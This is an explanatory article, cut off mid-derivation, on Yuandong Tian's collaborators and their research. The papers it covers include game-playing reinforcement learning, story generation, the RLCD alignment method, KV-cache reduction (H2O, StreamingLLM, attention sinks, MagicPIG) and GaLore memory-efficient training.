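# Yuandong Tian's collaborators and interns, and their work on efficient and reasoning language models

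## Tian's years at Meta and his early collaborators

Yuandong Tian is a computer scientist who spent more than a decade at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab (formerly Facebook AI Research), and became a research scientist director there. Tian earned a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University in 2013 and worked on Google's self-driving car team in 2013 and 2014. According to Tian's homepage in late 2025, Tian also co-led the reasoning work for Llama 4, one of Meta's language models, while in the company's GenAI group. Tian's early papers mostly concern games and search, while the best-known later ones concern language models. H2O and StreamingLLM reduce the memory a model needs while it runs, GaLore reduces the memory it needs in training, and Coconut lets a model reason without writing its steps out as text. Each of these four papers has one of Tian's collaborators as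 its first author.

On 22 October 2025 Meta told staff it was cutting jobs in its AI unit, roughly 600 according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). By mid-November Tian had left and was speaking publicly about the company. In an interview covered in The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025), he blamed limited computing resources for conflicts inside Meta after language models became everyone's priority.

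Tian next became one of eight co-founders of a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence. It launched publicly on 13 May 2026 with fewer than 30 employees and no product, having raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs it. The founders want to build AI that improves AI, starting by automating AI research. They had published no concrete technical results at launch, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Tian explained the move in a Chinese-language interview, Huxiu's *在AI时代，我们该如何找到自己的意义* (2026), saying that small teams were getting faster than big ones and that Recursive offered a co-founder role, while most of the other start-ups that called offered a job as head of research. The work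 there is on modelling, post-training (training after a model has learned from raw text) and the software that steers AI agents.

Tian already knew two or three of the founders. Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London who later worked at Google DeepMind, had been his colleague at Meta, and they had written two planning papers together. In *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (2023), Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues trained a network to compress stretches of behaviour into short codes, then searched over the codes instead of raw movements, which greatly reduces the computation needed to plan for a body with many joints. Jiang was also first author of *H-GAP* (2024), which applied a related approach to a simulated humanoid.

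### Reading an author list

Tian's co-authors included interns, permanent staff at Meta, visiting academics and outside researchers. Interns are usually doctoral students who spend some months at the company under a staff researcher. Visiting academics keep a university post and spend part of their time at the lab. Outside co-authors may have no link to Meta, and are often on a paper because they supervise the intern. One person can hold several of these roles within a few years, and finding out which one applied to a given paper usually requires a footnote, a thesis or a personal page.

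Author order gives limited evidence of who did what on a paper. By convention in machine learning, the first author did most of the hands-on work and the last is a senior person who supervised it, but a middle position reveals little about someone's role. The entry *Yuandong Tian* in DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, includes three papers led by Kevin Yang. Tian is second and the Berkeley professor Dan Klein last on Re3 (2022), while Klein is second and Tian last on DOC (2023) and RLCD (2024). Tian may have taken over more of the supervision, or the senior authors may have taken turns being last, but the author order doesn't show which.

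Tian's homepage lists him and Anima Anandkumar as equal advisors on GaLore, and him and Brandon Amos as equal advisors on AdvPrompter, a paper on attacking language models with generated prompts. DBLP omits this credit, so a reader who relies on it alone sees only that Tian was the last author. The credit is evidence of who supervised the work, since the authors agreed to print it, but not of who had the idea.

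Mentors' own pages are a better guide to who mentored whom. Vineet's *Interns* page, which covers students mentored or co-mentored at Microsoft Research, lists Tianjun Zhang of Berkeley for 2022–23, when Zhang was also publishing with Tian. A student can have an academic adviser and mentors at two rival companies at once, so a paper shared with one of them is weak evidence that the student was that person's protégé.

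### Yuxin Wu

Wu's first paper with Tian, *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (2017), used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the shooter Doom. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and learns to favour the actions that earned them. The Doom agent worked from the screen image and had no access to its opponents' hidden data. Its network had two outputs, an "actor" that chose the next action and a "critic" that estimated how well the game was likely to go from there. Training made the actor's choices more likely when a stretch of play turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely when it turned out worse.

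An untrained agent dies before it learns anything, so Wu and Tian used a curriculum in which the enemies were slow and fragile at first and got tougher as the agent improved. Their bot, which Wu calls "F1", won the 2016 ViZDoom competition's track for a map known in advance, taking 10 of the 11 games it played and finishing 35% ahead of the runner-up. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun won the harder track, on unseen maps, with a different method. Dosovitskiy later co-founded Recursive with Tian, who told Huxiu that they had known each other since both were working on reinforcement learning.

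The second project, *ELF* (2017), by Tian, Qucheng Gong, Wenling Shang, Wu and Larry Zitnick, is a platform that runs many copies of a game in parallel and sends their states to a learning program in batches. Reinforcement learning needs enormous numbers of games, and in 2017 running them was often the slow part. *ELF* came with Mini-RTS, a simplified strategy game that ran at 40,000 frames per second on a single laptop core. With six processor cores and one graphics chip, the team could train a bot to play the full game in about a day, and bots trained with the best settings beat the built-in opponent more than 70% of the time. That opponent followed fixed rules, so the result is better evidence of the platform's speed than of the bot's strength.

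The better test came two years later, when Tian led ELF OpenGo, an open re-creation of DeepMind's AlphaZero for Go. It trained on 2,000 graphics chips for nine days, then won 20–0 against four top-30 professionals. It played on one chip with 50 seconds a move, while the professionals had unlimited time. Wu is not an author of OpenGo, although Wu's homepage lists it as a project that ELF made possible. Wu's remaining paper with Tian, from 2018, is about agents that navigate simulated houses.

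After that the two careers separate. Wu worked on computer vision at FAIR, creating detectron2, a widely used library for detecting objects in images, and then worked at Google Brain. In 2023 Wu co-founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) names four founders, Yang Zhilin, Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu, and says all four were still at the firm in September 2025. An April 2026 copy of Wu's homepage mentions building foundation models at Moonshot but not co-founding the company. The most recent listing, Tech Buzz China's *WU Yuxin* (2026), gives Wu's role as co-founder and research lead on 10 June 2026.

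The research role seems to be hands-on. In March 2026 Yang, Wu and Zhou led dozens of researchers in redesigning the residual connection, the running sum that carries each layer's results to later layers in a large model. The new design lets each layer select which earlier results to use, and GMT8 Press' *Kimi's release of technical report receives praise from Musk* (2026) puts the gain in training efficiency at 1.25 times for a model with 48 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described it as a possible rival to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost.

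It is hard to say how much of that goes back to FAIR, let alone to Tian. The one connection is reinforcement learning infrastructure. ELF was an example of it, and Tech Buzz China quotes Wu as saying that it "is indeed a huge challenge." But Wu's best-known work from the Meta years is in vision, with people other than Tian.

### Xinyun Chen

Tian's homepage lists eight papers by Chen, most of them about programs and five written with Jishen Zhao's group in San Diego. The one to start with has only two authors, so it is easier to tell who did what.

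*Learning to Perform Local Rewriting for Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) deals with problems such as routing delivery vans, which have far too many possible solutions to check them all. Chen and Tian started with a complete but poor solution and improved it in small steps, whereas earlier neural methods mostly built a solution one piece at a time and could not correct early mistakes. At each step, one network picks a region of the solution to change, and a second picks a rule to apply there, such as moving one customer to another place in a van's route. The program applies the rule and uses the resulting improvement as the reward for training both networks.

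Chen and Tian tested the method on van routing, job scheduling and simplifying algebraic expressions. It beat Google's OR-tools, a standard optimisation package, on the first two, and the simplifier inside Z3, a well-known theorem prover, on the third. The method needs a person to supply sensible rewriting rules. It is much less useful where nobody can write such rules, or where every small change makes the solution worse before it gets better.

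*Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis Beyond Domain-Specific Languages* (2021), which Chen wrote with Dawn Song of Berkeley and Tian, is about writing a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Knowing what the variables hold partway through a program helps in writing the rest, but a network that writes C piece by piece can't run the unfinished code to find out, because it doesn't compile. So they trained a second network to estimate what the unfinished program would have computed so far, as a vector of numbers, and fed the estimate to the network that writes the next piece. The system got 55.2% of simple C programs right, around 20 points more than methods without the estimated execution. These programs had loops and branches but were only a few dozen symbols long, much simpler than the code that language models write today.

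Chen continued to work on the subject, and by 2023 was at Google DeepMind and the first author of *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, in which a model repairs its code using the results of running it and its own explanation of the code. By then, models could write whole programs that a real computer could run.

### Tianjun Zhang

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Zhang worked with Tian mostly on exploration, the problem of what an agent should do when rewards are so rare that it may never find one. The usual remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A popular way to measure unfamiliarity is to train one network to predict the output of a second network that is random and fixed. The predictions are bad for states the agent has seldom seen.

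The trouble with a plain bonus, as Zhang, Tian and colleagues argued in *NovelD* (2021), is that the agent gets stuck on the first new thing it finds. Put it where four corridors meet and it will explore one of them at length and neglect the others. Their fix is to pay for crossing the border into unfamiliar territory and nothing for wandering about inside it:

bonus = max(novelty of the new state − α × novelty of the old state, 0)

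Here α is a constant, and the agent receives the reward only the first time it reaches a state in an episode. The difference is small when both states are equally unfamiliar and large when only the new one is. The reward is then about the same at each frontier, so the agent keeps going back to all of them. On MiniGrid, a set of small maze puzzles whose layout changes every time, NovelD solved all the static tasks within 120 million steps, while the previous best method had solved half.

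A year later, in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), Mikael Henaff, Roberta Raileanu, Minqi Jiang and Rocktäschel found that methods of this family depend heavily on that first-visit rule, which works well in a small, clean maze but not in a large or noisy world. There, hardly any state occurs twice, so the rule filters out almost nothing.

*MADE* (2021), which Zhang led jointly with Paria Rashidinejad, takes a theoretical approach to the same problem. The method rewards a new policy for spending time in states that the earlier policies, taken together, rarely visited. The paper proves guarantees for a simplified setting and reports faster learning on MiniGrid and on simulated robots.

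Zhang and Kevin Yang also joined Tian's older work on search-space partitioning. Linnan Wang, Rodrigo Fonseca and Tian had begun it in 2020 with a method for optimising functions that can only be evaluated one point at a time, when each evaluation takes significant time or computation. The method samples some points, sorts them into good and bad, and fits a boundary between the two groups. It then splits each side in the same way, which produces a tree of regions. The search takes most of its samples from the promising regions but still tries the others occasionally. Two teams extended the method for an optimisation contest in 2020 and finished third and eighth. Yang and Zhang were equal first authors on *Learning Space Partitions for Path Planning* (2021), which analysed mathematically when such splitting should help and applied it to navigation, ordering a compiler's steps and designing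 molecules.

Zhang later worked on language models as well. Shishir Patil and Zhang wrote *Gorilla* (2023) at Berkeley with Xin Wang and Joseph Gonzalez. The paper describes a model trained to write correct calls to other software.

### Kevin Yang

After the partitioning papers, Yang's work with Tian turned to text. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks with many layers. For each token, every layer computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that represents the token in its context. In a step called attention, the model gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and combines the tokens' information in those proportions. The model uses the top layer's hidden state to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it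 to the text and repeats the process.

That loop has no step for planning ahead. The models of 2022 could also take in only a few thousand tokens at once, so long stories tended to drift from their premise. In *Re3* (2022), Yang, Tian, Nanyun Peng and Klein addressed these problems with a program that prompts the model in stages. The model first writes a plan with a setting, characters and an outline. For each new passage, the program assembles a fresh prompt from the relevant parts of the plan and of the story so far. The model drafts several continuations, other models rank them for coherence and relevance, and a final step corrects contradictions, such as changes in a character's details. The stories ran to over two thousand words. The share that human readers judged to have a coherent overall plot was 14 percentage points higher than for stories of similar length generated directly by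 the same model, and the share judged relevant to the premise was 20 points higher.

*DOC* (2023) did more of the work at the planning stage, using a hierarchical outline that broke main points into detailed ones. A controller adjusted the model's next-token probabilities to keep each passage to its own point. Readers preferred *DOC*'s stories to Re3's by 22.5 points on plot coherence and 20.7 on interest. Tian has a personal interest in fiction, since he told Huxiu that he is also a novelist and gave this as a reason for trying a different life.

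### RLCD

Yang's third language-model paper with Tian is about alignment, here meaning getting a model to follow a principle such as "be harmless". The usual method is to train the model on people's choices between pairs of answers, which is slow and expensive. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had replaced the people with a model. In this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model gives two answers to the same prompt, and then a model judges which one fits the principle better.

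Yang, Klein, Asli Celikyilmaz, Peng and Tian saw a problem with the pairs. Two answers to one prompt are often about equally good, and a small model is a poor judge of fine differences, so many of the labels are close to coin tosses. RLCD (the letters stand for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) makes the two answers different on purpose:

1. Take a user's request and write two versions of the prompt. One contains a phrase asking for a harmless reply, the other a phrase asking for a harmful one. The wording should otherwise match as closely as possible, so that the answers don't also differ in length or style.
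2. Have the unaligned model answer both.
3. Label the answer to the first prompt as the better one. Nobody compares the two, neither a person nor a model.
4. Remove the added phrases and train a preference model on many such pairs. It learns to give a request and an answer a score, with the "better" answer scoring higher.
5. Use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the language model comes to give high-scoring answers to ordinary requests with no added phrase.

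The labels are still sometimes wrong. A model may answer acceptably despite the harmful instruction, or badly despite the harmless one, and RLCD has no step that detects this. The method relies on these errors being less common than those a weak judge makes when comparing two nearly identical answers.

The team tested RLCD on harmlessness, helpfulness and writing interesting story outlines, a task from Yang's earlier papers. They always aligned LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They generated the pairs with that same model in one set of runs and with the 30-billion-parameter version in another. They compared RLCD with RLAIF and with context distillation, which trains the model to imitate its own answers to the favourable prompt. Human raters and GPT-4 judged the results, and RLCD beat both methods on all three tasks, with pairs from either model.

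Both of those models are small by today's standards, and the case for RLCD depends on the judge being weak. A stronger model can tell two similar answers apart, and RLAIF's labels then have their own advantage, because they are based on what the answers contain, while RLCD's are based only on what the prompts asked for.

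## H2O and StreamingLLM: running models with less memory

Each time a transformer writes a token, every layer computes three vectors for it: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into attention weights, and averages the values using those weights. For a query q and keys of length d,

weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

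An earlier token's key and value never change, so the software stores them in the KV cache rather than recomputing them at every step.

The key-value cache gets big quickly. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, each token needs 2 vectors in each of 32 layers, with 4,096 values per vector and 2 bytes per value. That comes to 0.5 MiB per token, so a full context of 4,096 tokens takes 2 GiB. Seven users with full contexts need 14 GiB for their caches, more than the roughly 13 GiB that the model's weights take. The chip also has to read the whole cache for every new token, so a long cache slows generation.

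Tian and Beidi Chen, a researcher at Meta and Carnegie Mellon, had already worked on a related kind of waste. In Deja Vu (2023), Zichang Liu, Tian, Chen and others found that a model needs only part of its network for any given input, and that a small predictor can pick out that part in advance, so the model can skip the rest of its weights. The next two projects skip some of the text instead.

### H2O

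In *H2O*, Zhenyu Zhang, Ying Sheng and colleagues (2023) ran OPT, an older family of Meta models, on Wikipedia text. They found that in almost every layer, more than 95% of attention weights were negligible, meaning below 1% of the largest weight at that step. When they added up the attention each token received over many steps, a few tokens had received most of it. They called these tokens heavy hitters (H2O stands for "heavy-hitter oracle"), and masking them made accuracy drop drastically.

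H2O fixes the size of the cache and reserves half of it for the most recent tokens. For every other token in the cache, it keeps a running total of the attention that token has received. When the cache is full and a new token arrives, H2O evicts the token with the lowest total. Each layer runs several parallel attention computations, called heads, and H2O does this separately for each one, so one head may keep a token that another has dropped. Ideally, the totals would include attention from tokens the model has yet to write, but totals over past steps worked equally well in the tests.

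A running total favours old tokens because they have had more steps to collect attention. The team tried averages instead, but the results got worse.

The paper also has a theorem. Let f(S) score how useful a set S of kept tokens is. If f is submodular, which means that adding a token to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one, then the set that H2O keeps satisfies

f(kept set) ≥ (1 − α)(1 − 1/e) · (best possible f) − β

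where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, and α and β allow for errors that build up along the way. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption mild, which seems generous. Two tokens are sometimes useful only together, such as a name and the phone number that goes with it, and then the second adds more once the first is there. The theorem is also about the score f and makes no promise about the quality of the text. It gives a reason to try the greedy rule, and the case for the rule rests on the experiments.

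Those covered OPT, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX models from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. These are the accuracies of OPT-30B on four multiple-choice tests, with the combined cache at 20% of full size:

| Test | Full cache | Recent tokens only | Heavy hitters only | H2O (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 78.5% | 55.8% | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 43.2% | 25.2% | 26.6% | 43.0% |
| MathQA | 26.2% | 20.9% | 22.0% | 26.9% |
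| Winogrande | 70.2% | 49.2% | 47.4% | 69.1% |

Keeping only recent tokens gives scores close to chance. Keeping only heavy hitters is not much better, except on PiQA, so the method needs both.

These tests are easier for H2O than they look, though, because each prompt contained five worked examples before the question. A model with a full cache and just one example did nearly as well as H2O on three of the four tests where the paper makes that comparison, so much of what H2O discarded was repetition. With one example or none, some tasks needed 30–40% of the cache. Summarising news articles is a harder test because the content is spread through the text. H2O still matched the full cache there while keeping only 20% of it, in cases where keeping just the recent tokens failed even at 60%.

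H2O's reported throughput is up to 29 times that of two common systems, DeepSpeed and Hugging Face Accelerate, and up to 3 times that of FlexGen, the system on which the team built H2O. The 29-fold gain comes from running a 30-billion-parameter model on a T4, a chip with 16 GB of memory. The model doesn't fit, so the software must keep fetching data from the main processor's memory. On one summarisation dataset, Accelerate generated 0.23 tokens a second, FlexGen 3.29 and H2O 6.70. FlexGen was therefore already about 14 times as fast as Accelerate, and H2O about doubled FlexGen's speed. On an A100, a much larger chip, H2O cut the time for the same batch of work by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9 compared with FlexGen.

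### The theory papers

Tian and Beidi Chen were also writing theory about why attention concentrates on a few tokens. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Yiping Wang and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month before *H2O*, analysed how a single-layer transformer learns to predict the next token. The analysis assumed very long inputs, no information about word order, and an output layer that learns much faster than the attention layer. Attention starts out uniform, then shifts towards tokens that are distinctive for a particular next token. Among those, it favours the ones that often occur together with the current token. Words that appear everywhere lose attention. Eventually the change slows to a logarithmic rate and the pattern looks frozen, which is the "snap" in the title.

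The theory in *Scan and Snap* resembles a finding in *H2O*, where Zhang and colleagues reported that a word's accumulated attention correlates with how often it co-occurs with others. But the record doesn't show that the theory led to the method. *H2O* doesn't cite *Scan and Snap*, and it credits earlier work by other people for its look at sparsity. The match is also loose, because the theory predicts which tokens matter to one query, while H2O adds up attention over all queries.

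*JoMA*, by Tian, Wang and colleagues, came out in October 2023, too late to have shaped H2O. It extends the analysis to several layers and to the nonlinear step that follows attention in a real transformer. With that step included, attention first becomes sparse as the model learns the strongest associations, then denser as it picks up weaker ones. This pattern was clear in small models trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, but fainter in the existing OPT and Pythia models. Zhenyu Zhang is a co-author, but *JoMA* cites neither *H2O* nor StreamingLLM. The theory was probably developed alongside the engineering, by the same people interested in the same phenomenon. Neither theory paper could have predicted the next discovery, because it concerns a token's position, which *Scan and Snap* leaves out by assumption.

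### StreamingLLM

In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, a student at MIT, was an intern at Meta, where his task was to make a model handle conversations longer than any it had seen in training. The obvious solution, a sliding window that keeps only the latest tokens in the cache, fails badly as soon as the very first tokens are dropped.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured how keeping a text's first tokens in the cache affects perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158. With the first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020, it had a perplexity of 5.40. When the team replaced those first 4 tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the benefit of keeping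 the first tokens had little to do with their meaning.

The explanation is that the formula for attention weights makes them sum to 1, so a head must assign all of its attention even when no token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first one, and training makes the first token the place where this spare attention goes, which Xiao named an attention sink. In Llama-2-7B, the first token often receives more than half of all attention, even from a token 4,000 places later.

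If the sink has weight 90 and ten ordinary tokens have weight 1 each before the weights are divided by their total, each ordinary token gets 1%. Evicting the sink cuts the total from 100 to 10, so each ordinary token now gets 10%. Their weights relative to each other haven't changed, but the average passed to the next layer contains ten times as much of each token. The later layers weren't trained on such inputs, and the error compounds from layer to layer.

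StreamingLLM permanently keeps the first four tokens, along with a sliding window of the most recent ones. It must number tokens by their position in the cache rather than in the text, or the position numbers would soon exceed those used in training. With this method, Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens of text from 100 books, without retraining.

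Models differ in how much they depend on attention sinks. Removing the initial tokens raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from about 10 to 3,360, but raised Falcon-7B's only from 12 to 18.

StreamingLLM's speedup of up to 22.2 times per token is relative to a sliding window that recomputes all its keys and values for each new token. The comparison is fair because that was the only other method with acceptable quality on such long texts, but the figure isn't a speedup over ordinary use of a model with a cache. StreamingLLM and the sliding window used about the same amount of memory.

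Xiao and colleagues suspected that models needed four initial tokens rather than one because they had never had a consistent first token in training and had learned to use several as sinks. To check, they trained models of 160 million parameters from scratch, one of them with a special sink token at the start of every training sample. In streaming, that model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only its sink token and recent text. The ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with more than one. The two models performed about the same on seven standard benchmarks. But the new model depended far more on its sink token. Without it, perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model without its initial tokens.

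Parts of this were already known. Xiao's account, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, published by MIT HAN Lab in August 2025, cites earlier work on BERT, a Google language model, in which researchers saw heavy attention to punctuation and separator marks and interpreted it as a way of doing nothing. It also cites Evan Miller, who had complained in a blog post that the formula always makes a head attend to something, and proposed adding 1 to the denominator. When Xiao's team tested his change, the model still relied on other early tokens. The team's new contributions were the link between sinks and the failure of the sliding window, and a fix that works on existing models.

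In the thesis, Xiao names Mike Lewis, Tian and Beidi Chen as mentors for the internship but does not say who first suspected the initial tokens. In the 2025 account, Xiao describes plotting the attention patterns and borrowing the word "sink" from graph theory, where it means a node that receives flow and passes none on.

### Evicted text and MagicPIG

StreamingLLM keeps a model fluent indefinitely, even over 4 million tokens, but the model can use only the text still in its cache. Xiao and colleagues tested this by asking about a line from earlier in the text. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 75% when the answer lay 1,840 tokens back and zero when it lay 2,300 tokens back.

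H2O does somewhat better, since its heavy hitters can come from anywhere in the text. In a revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues compared H2O and StreamingLLM on summarising and on questions about a stack of ten documents, and StreamingLLM lost accuracy wherever the key passage had left its window. They also used StreamingLLM's renumbering of positions to run H2O over 4 million tokens, with lower perplexity. But H2O chooses which tokens to keep by the attention they have received so far. A door code mentioned once on page 3 may get no attention until someone asks for it on page 90, and by then H2O has probably discarded it. TechTalks' *How sparse attention solves the memory bottleneck in long-context LLMs* (2026) lists H2O among the early heuristic methods, alongside TOVA, which uses only the current step's attention.

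One method from Beidi Chen's group, again with Tian, evicts no tokens. In *MagicPIG*, Zhuoming Chen, Ranajoy Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024) disputed the premise that a few tokens receive nearly all the attention. They found layers in which the top 20% of tokens receive only 70–80% of it, and argued that sinks make attention look sparser than it is.

H2O's own measure of sparsity shows how that can happen. Suppose the sink takes 60% of the attention and a hundred other tokens take 0.4% each. All hundred fall below 1% of the largest weight, so the row counts as 99% sparse, although those tokens hold 40% of the attention. Ignoring them does little harm when the task is to find one sentence, but a lot when it is to work out which words occur most often in a long text. On the word-frequency task, even a method that always found the true top-scoring tokens lost accuracy.

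MagicPIG therefore samples. If a program picks tokens at random with probabilities equal to their attention weights, the average of their values is right in expectation, and small weights get their fair share. The catch is that computing the weights requires reading every key, which is the cost the method is supposed to avoid. Hashing gets around this. The program gives each key a code of b bits, where each bit records on which side of a random plane the vector falls, and repeats this in L separate tables. It gives the query codes in the same way and selects the keys whose code matches the query's in at least two tables. Vectors that point in similar directions match more often. If θ is the angle between query and key, one bit agrees with probability p = 1 − θ/π, and the chance of selecting the key is

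u = 1 − (1 − pᵇ)ᴸ − L·pᵇ·(1 − pᵇ)ᴸ⁻¹

The program knows u, each token's chance of selection, and corrects for it by dividing each selected token's weight by its u. A token with a 10% chance of selection then represents ten similar tokens. In practice, b is 9 or 10 and L is a few hundred. The program must also subtract the average key from all keys first, because queries and keys otherwise point in nearly opposite directions and almost none match.

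MagicPIG keeps the full cache and the hash tables in the main processor's memory, which is large but has only 10–20% of the graphics chip's bandwidth. It makes up for the lower bandwidth by reading only a few percent of the cache. Sinks and recent tokens stay on the graphics chip, much like StreamingLLM's cache, and MagicPIG samples from the rest. On a set of long-text tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 88.7% with full attention and 87.6% with MagicPIG at 4% of the computation. Quest, a rival method that loads the most promising blocks of the cache, scored 82.1% at 10%. MagicPIG raised throughput by 1.5 to 5 times, depending on the hardware.

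The loss is sometimes larger. In Chen and colleagues' own results, the same model falls from 77.6% to 72.7% on grade-school maths problems, although they put the loss below 2% across all kinds of tasks. Small errors in attention seem to harm step-by-step reasoning more than looking things up.

### Adoption, and what sinks are for

StreamingLLM spread quickly, probably because it takes a few lines of code and no training. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it to its software in October 2023, Hugging Face added it to its widely used Transformers library that December, and Nvidia added it to TensorRT-LLM, its software for serving models, in January 2024.

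The idea then moved from running models to designing them. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, with a sink built into each attention head. It is a single learned number s in the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(s) + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

where xᵢ is the score of token i. A head with nothing to attend to can let exp(s) take most of the total. According to the lab, OpenAI's documentation credits StreamingLLM. Mathematically, though, the design is closer to Miller's proposal, which is the same formula with s fixed at 0, than to the sink token in Xiao's experiment.

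Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, instead multiplies the output of each attention head by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. When a head has nothing useful to add, the gate can reduce its output to near zero. The head then no longer needs to direct its attention to the first token, so sinks largely disappear.

Whether models are better off without sinks depends on what sinks do. In Xiao's original explanation, they absorb leftover attention. Xiangming Gu and colleagues supported this by showing that sinks didn't form when they replaced the softmax, the function that makes the weights sum to 1, with alternatives that lack the constraint. Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that sinks also help by limiting how much attention blends tokens together. Every layer of attention does some blending, and in a deep model reading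 a long text, it can wipe out the differences between tokens. Barbero's team found sinks in 80% of the attention heads of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model. The two accounts are broadly compatible. The constraint explains why a sink has to be a token, and the blending explains why having one helps. A gate can limit blending without a token to absorb attention, which would explain how Qwen's designers could do without sinks without making the model worse.

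### Chen, Zhang and Xiao afterwards

Beidi Chen is the only collaborator on all of these papers: Deja Vu, both theory papers, *H2O*, StreamingLLM and MagicPIG. The 2023 papers list Chen at both Meta and Carnegie Mellon. MagicPIG, from October 2024, lists only Carnegie Mellon for Chen and for four of the other ten authors, including the first two. That makes it harder to describe the later work as coming out of Tian's lab, although Tian and four others from Meta were on the paper.

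In August 2025, Xiao was still writing about attention sinks on the website of Song Han's MIT lab. Han co-authored StreamingLLM, and in 2021 his lab had published SpAtten, which already used accumulated attention to decide which tokens to drop. Unlike SpAtten, H2O makes this choice separately for each head and always keeps recent tokens.

Zhenyu Zhang was at the University of Texas at Austin when *H2O* came out in June 2023 and when *JoMA* followed that October. Zhang and Chen then worked with Tian on *GaLore*.

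## GaLore: training models with less memory

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Besides the weights, the chip must hold the gradient, which records for each weight how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. It must also hold activations, the intermediate results from which it computes the gradient. The largest item is usually the optimizer state. Adam, the standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient G and one of the gradient squared:

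M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G
V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G²
step = M / (√V + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √V makes the steps about the same size for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *GaLore* that training LLaMA-7B takes at least 58 GB of memory: 14 GB for the weights, 14 GB for the gradient, 28 GB for Adam's averages and 2 GB for the activations.

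A popular way to save memory is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W = W₀ + BA. Only the thin matrices need optimizer state. If B has r columns and A has r rows, BA has rank at most r, so it can change the weights in only r independent directions. That is often enough for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that already works. It is a serious restriction when training from scratch, because the best weights may differ from the random starting weights in more than r directions. A variant called ReLoRA merges BA into the weights from time to time and starts a new pair, but it needs a period of ordinary training first.

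### How GaLore works

Jiawei Zhao, then a doctoral student at Caltech, led GaLore (short for gradient low-rank projection), with Zhenyu Zhang and Beidi Chen among the co-authors. The method trains all the weights and compresses only the optimizer state. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n:

1. Compute the full gradient G as usual.
2. Every 200 steps or so, compute the singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, which breaks G into separate directions and ranks them by how much of G each accounts for. Keep the first r columns of U as the projection matrix P. At other steps, reuse the old P.
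3. Compute R = PᵀG, which has only r rows.
4. Run Adam on R, so that M and V are also small, and call the resulting step N.
5. Project the step back to full size and update the weights: W ← W − ηαPN, where η is the learning rate and α a fixed scale.

Each update has rank at most r, as in LoRA. But P keeps changing, so the updates add up across many sets of directions, and the total change can have full rank.

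For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, Adam stores 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or 33.6 million. At rank 1,024, GaLore stores 8.4 million for its two averages and 4.2 million for P, or 12.6 million in total, 62.5% fewer than Adam. LoRA at the same rank would need 16.8 million numbers for optimizer state and another 8.4 million for A and B.

GaLore still computes the full gradient. To avoid storing it for all layers at once, the team updated each layer as soon as its gradient was ready and then discarded the gradient, a technique from earlier work by Kai Lv and colleagues. Compared with 8-bit Adam, which stores its averages in one byte per number, GaLore saved 13.5 GB on a 7-billion-parameter model through these layer-by-layer updates and 9.6 GB through projection. Ordinary Adam can use layer-by-layer updates too. When GaLore and 8-bit Adam both used them on a 1-billion-parameter model, GaLore took 5.63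 GB and 8-bit Adam took 6.93 GB.

### Why gradients might be low-rank

Projection does little harm if a few directions hold most of the gradient. Zhao and colleagues start from "reversible networks", a class that Tian and others had defined in 2020. There the gradient has the form

G = (1/N) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ)

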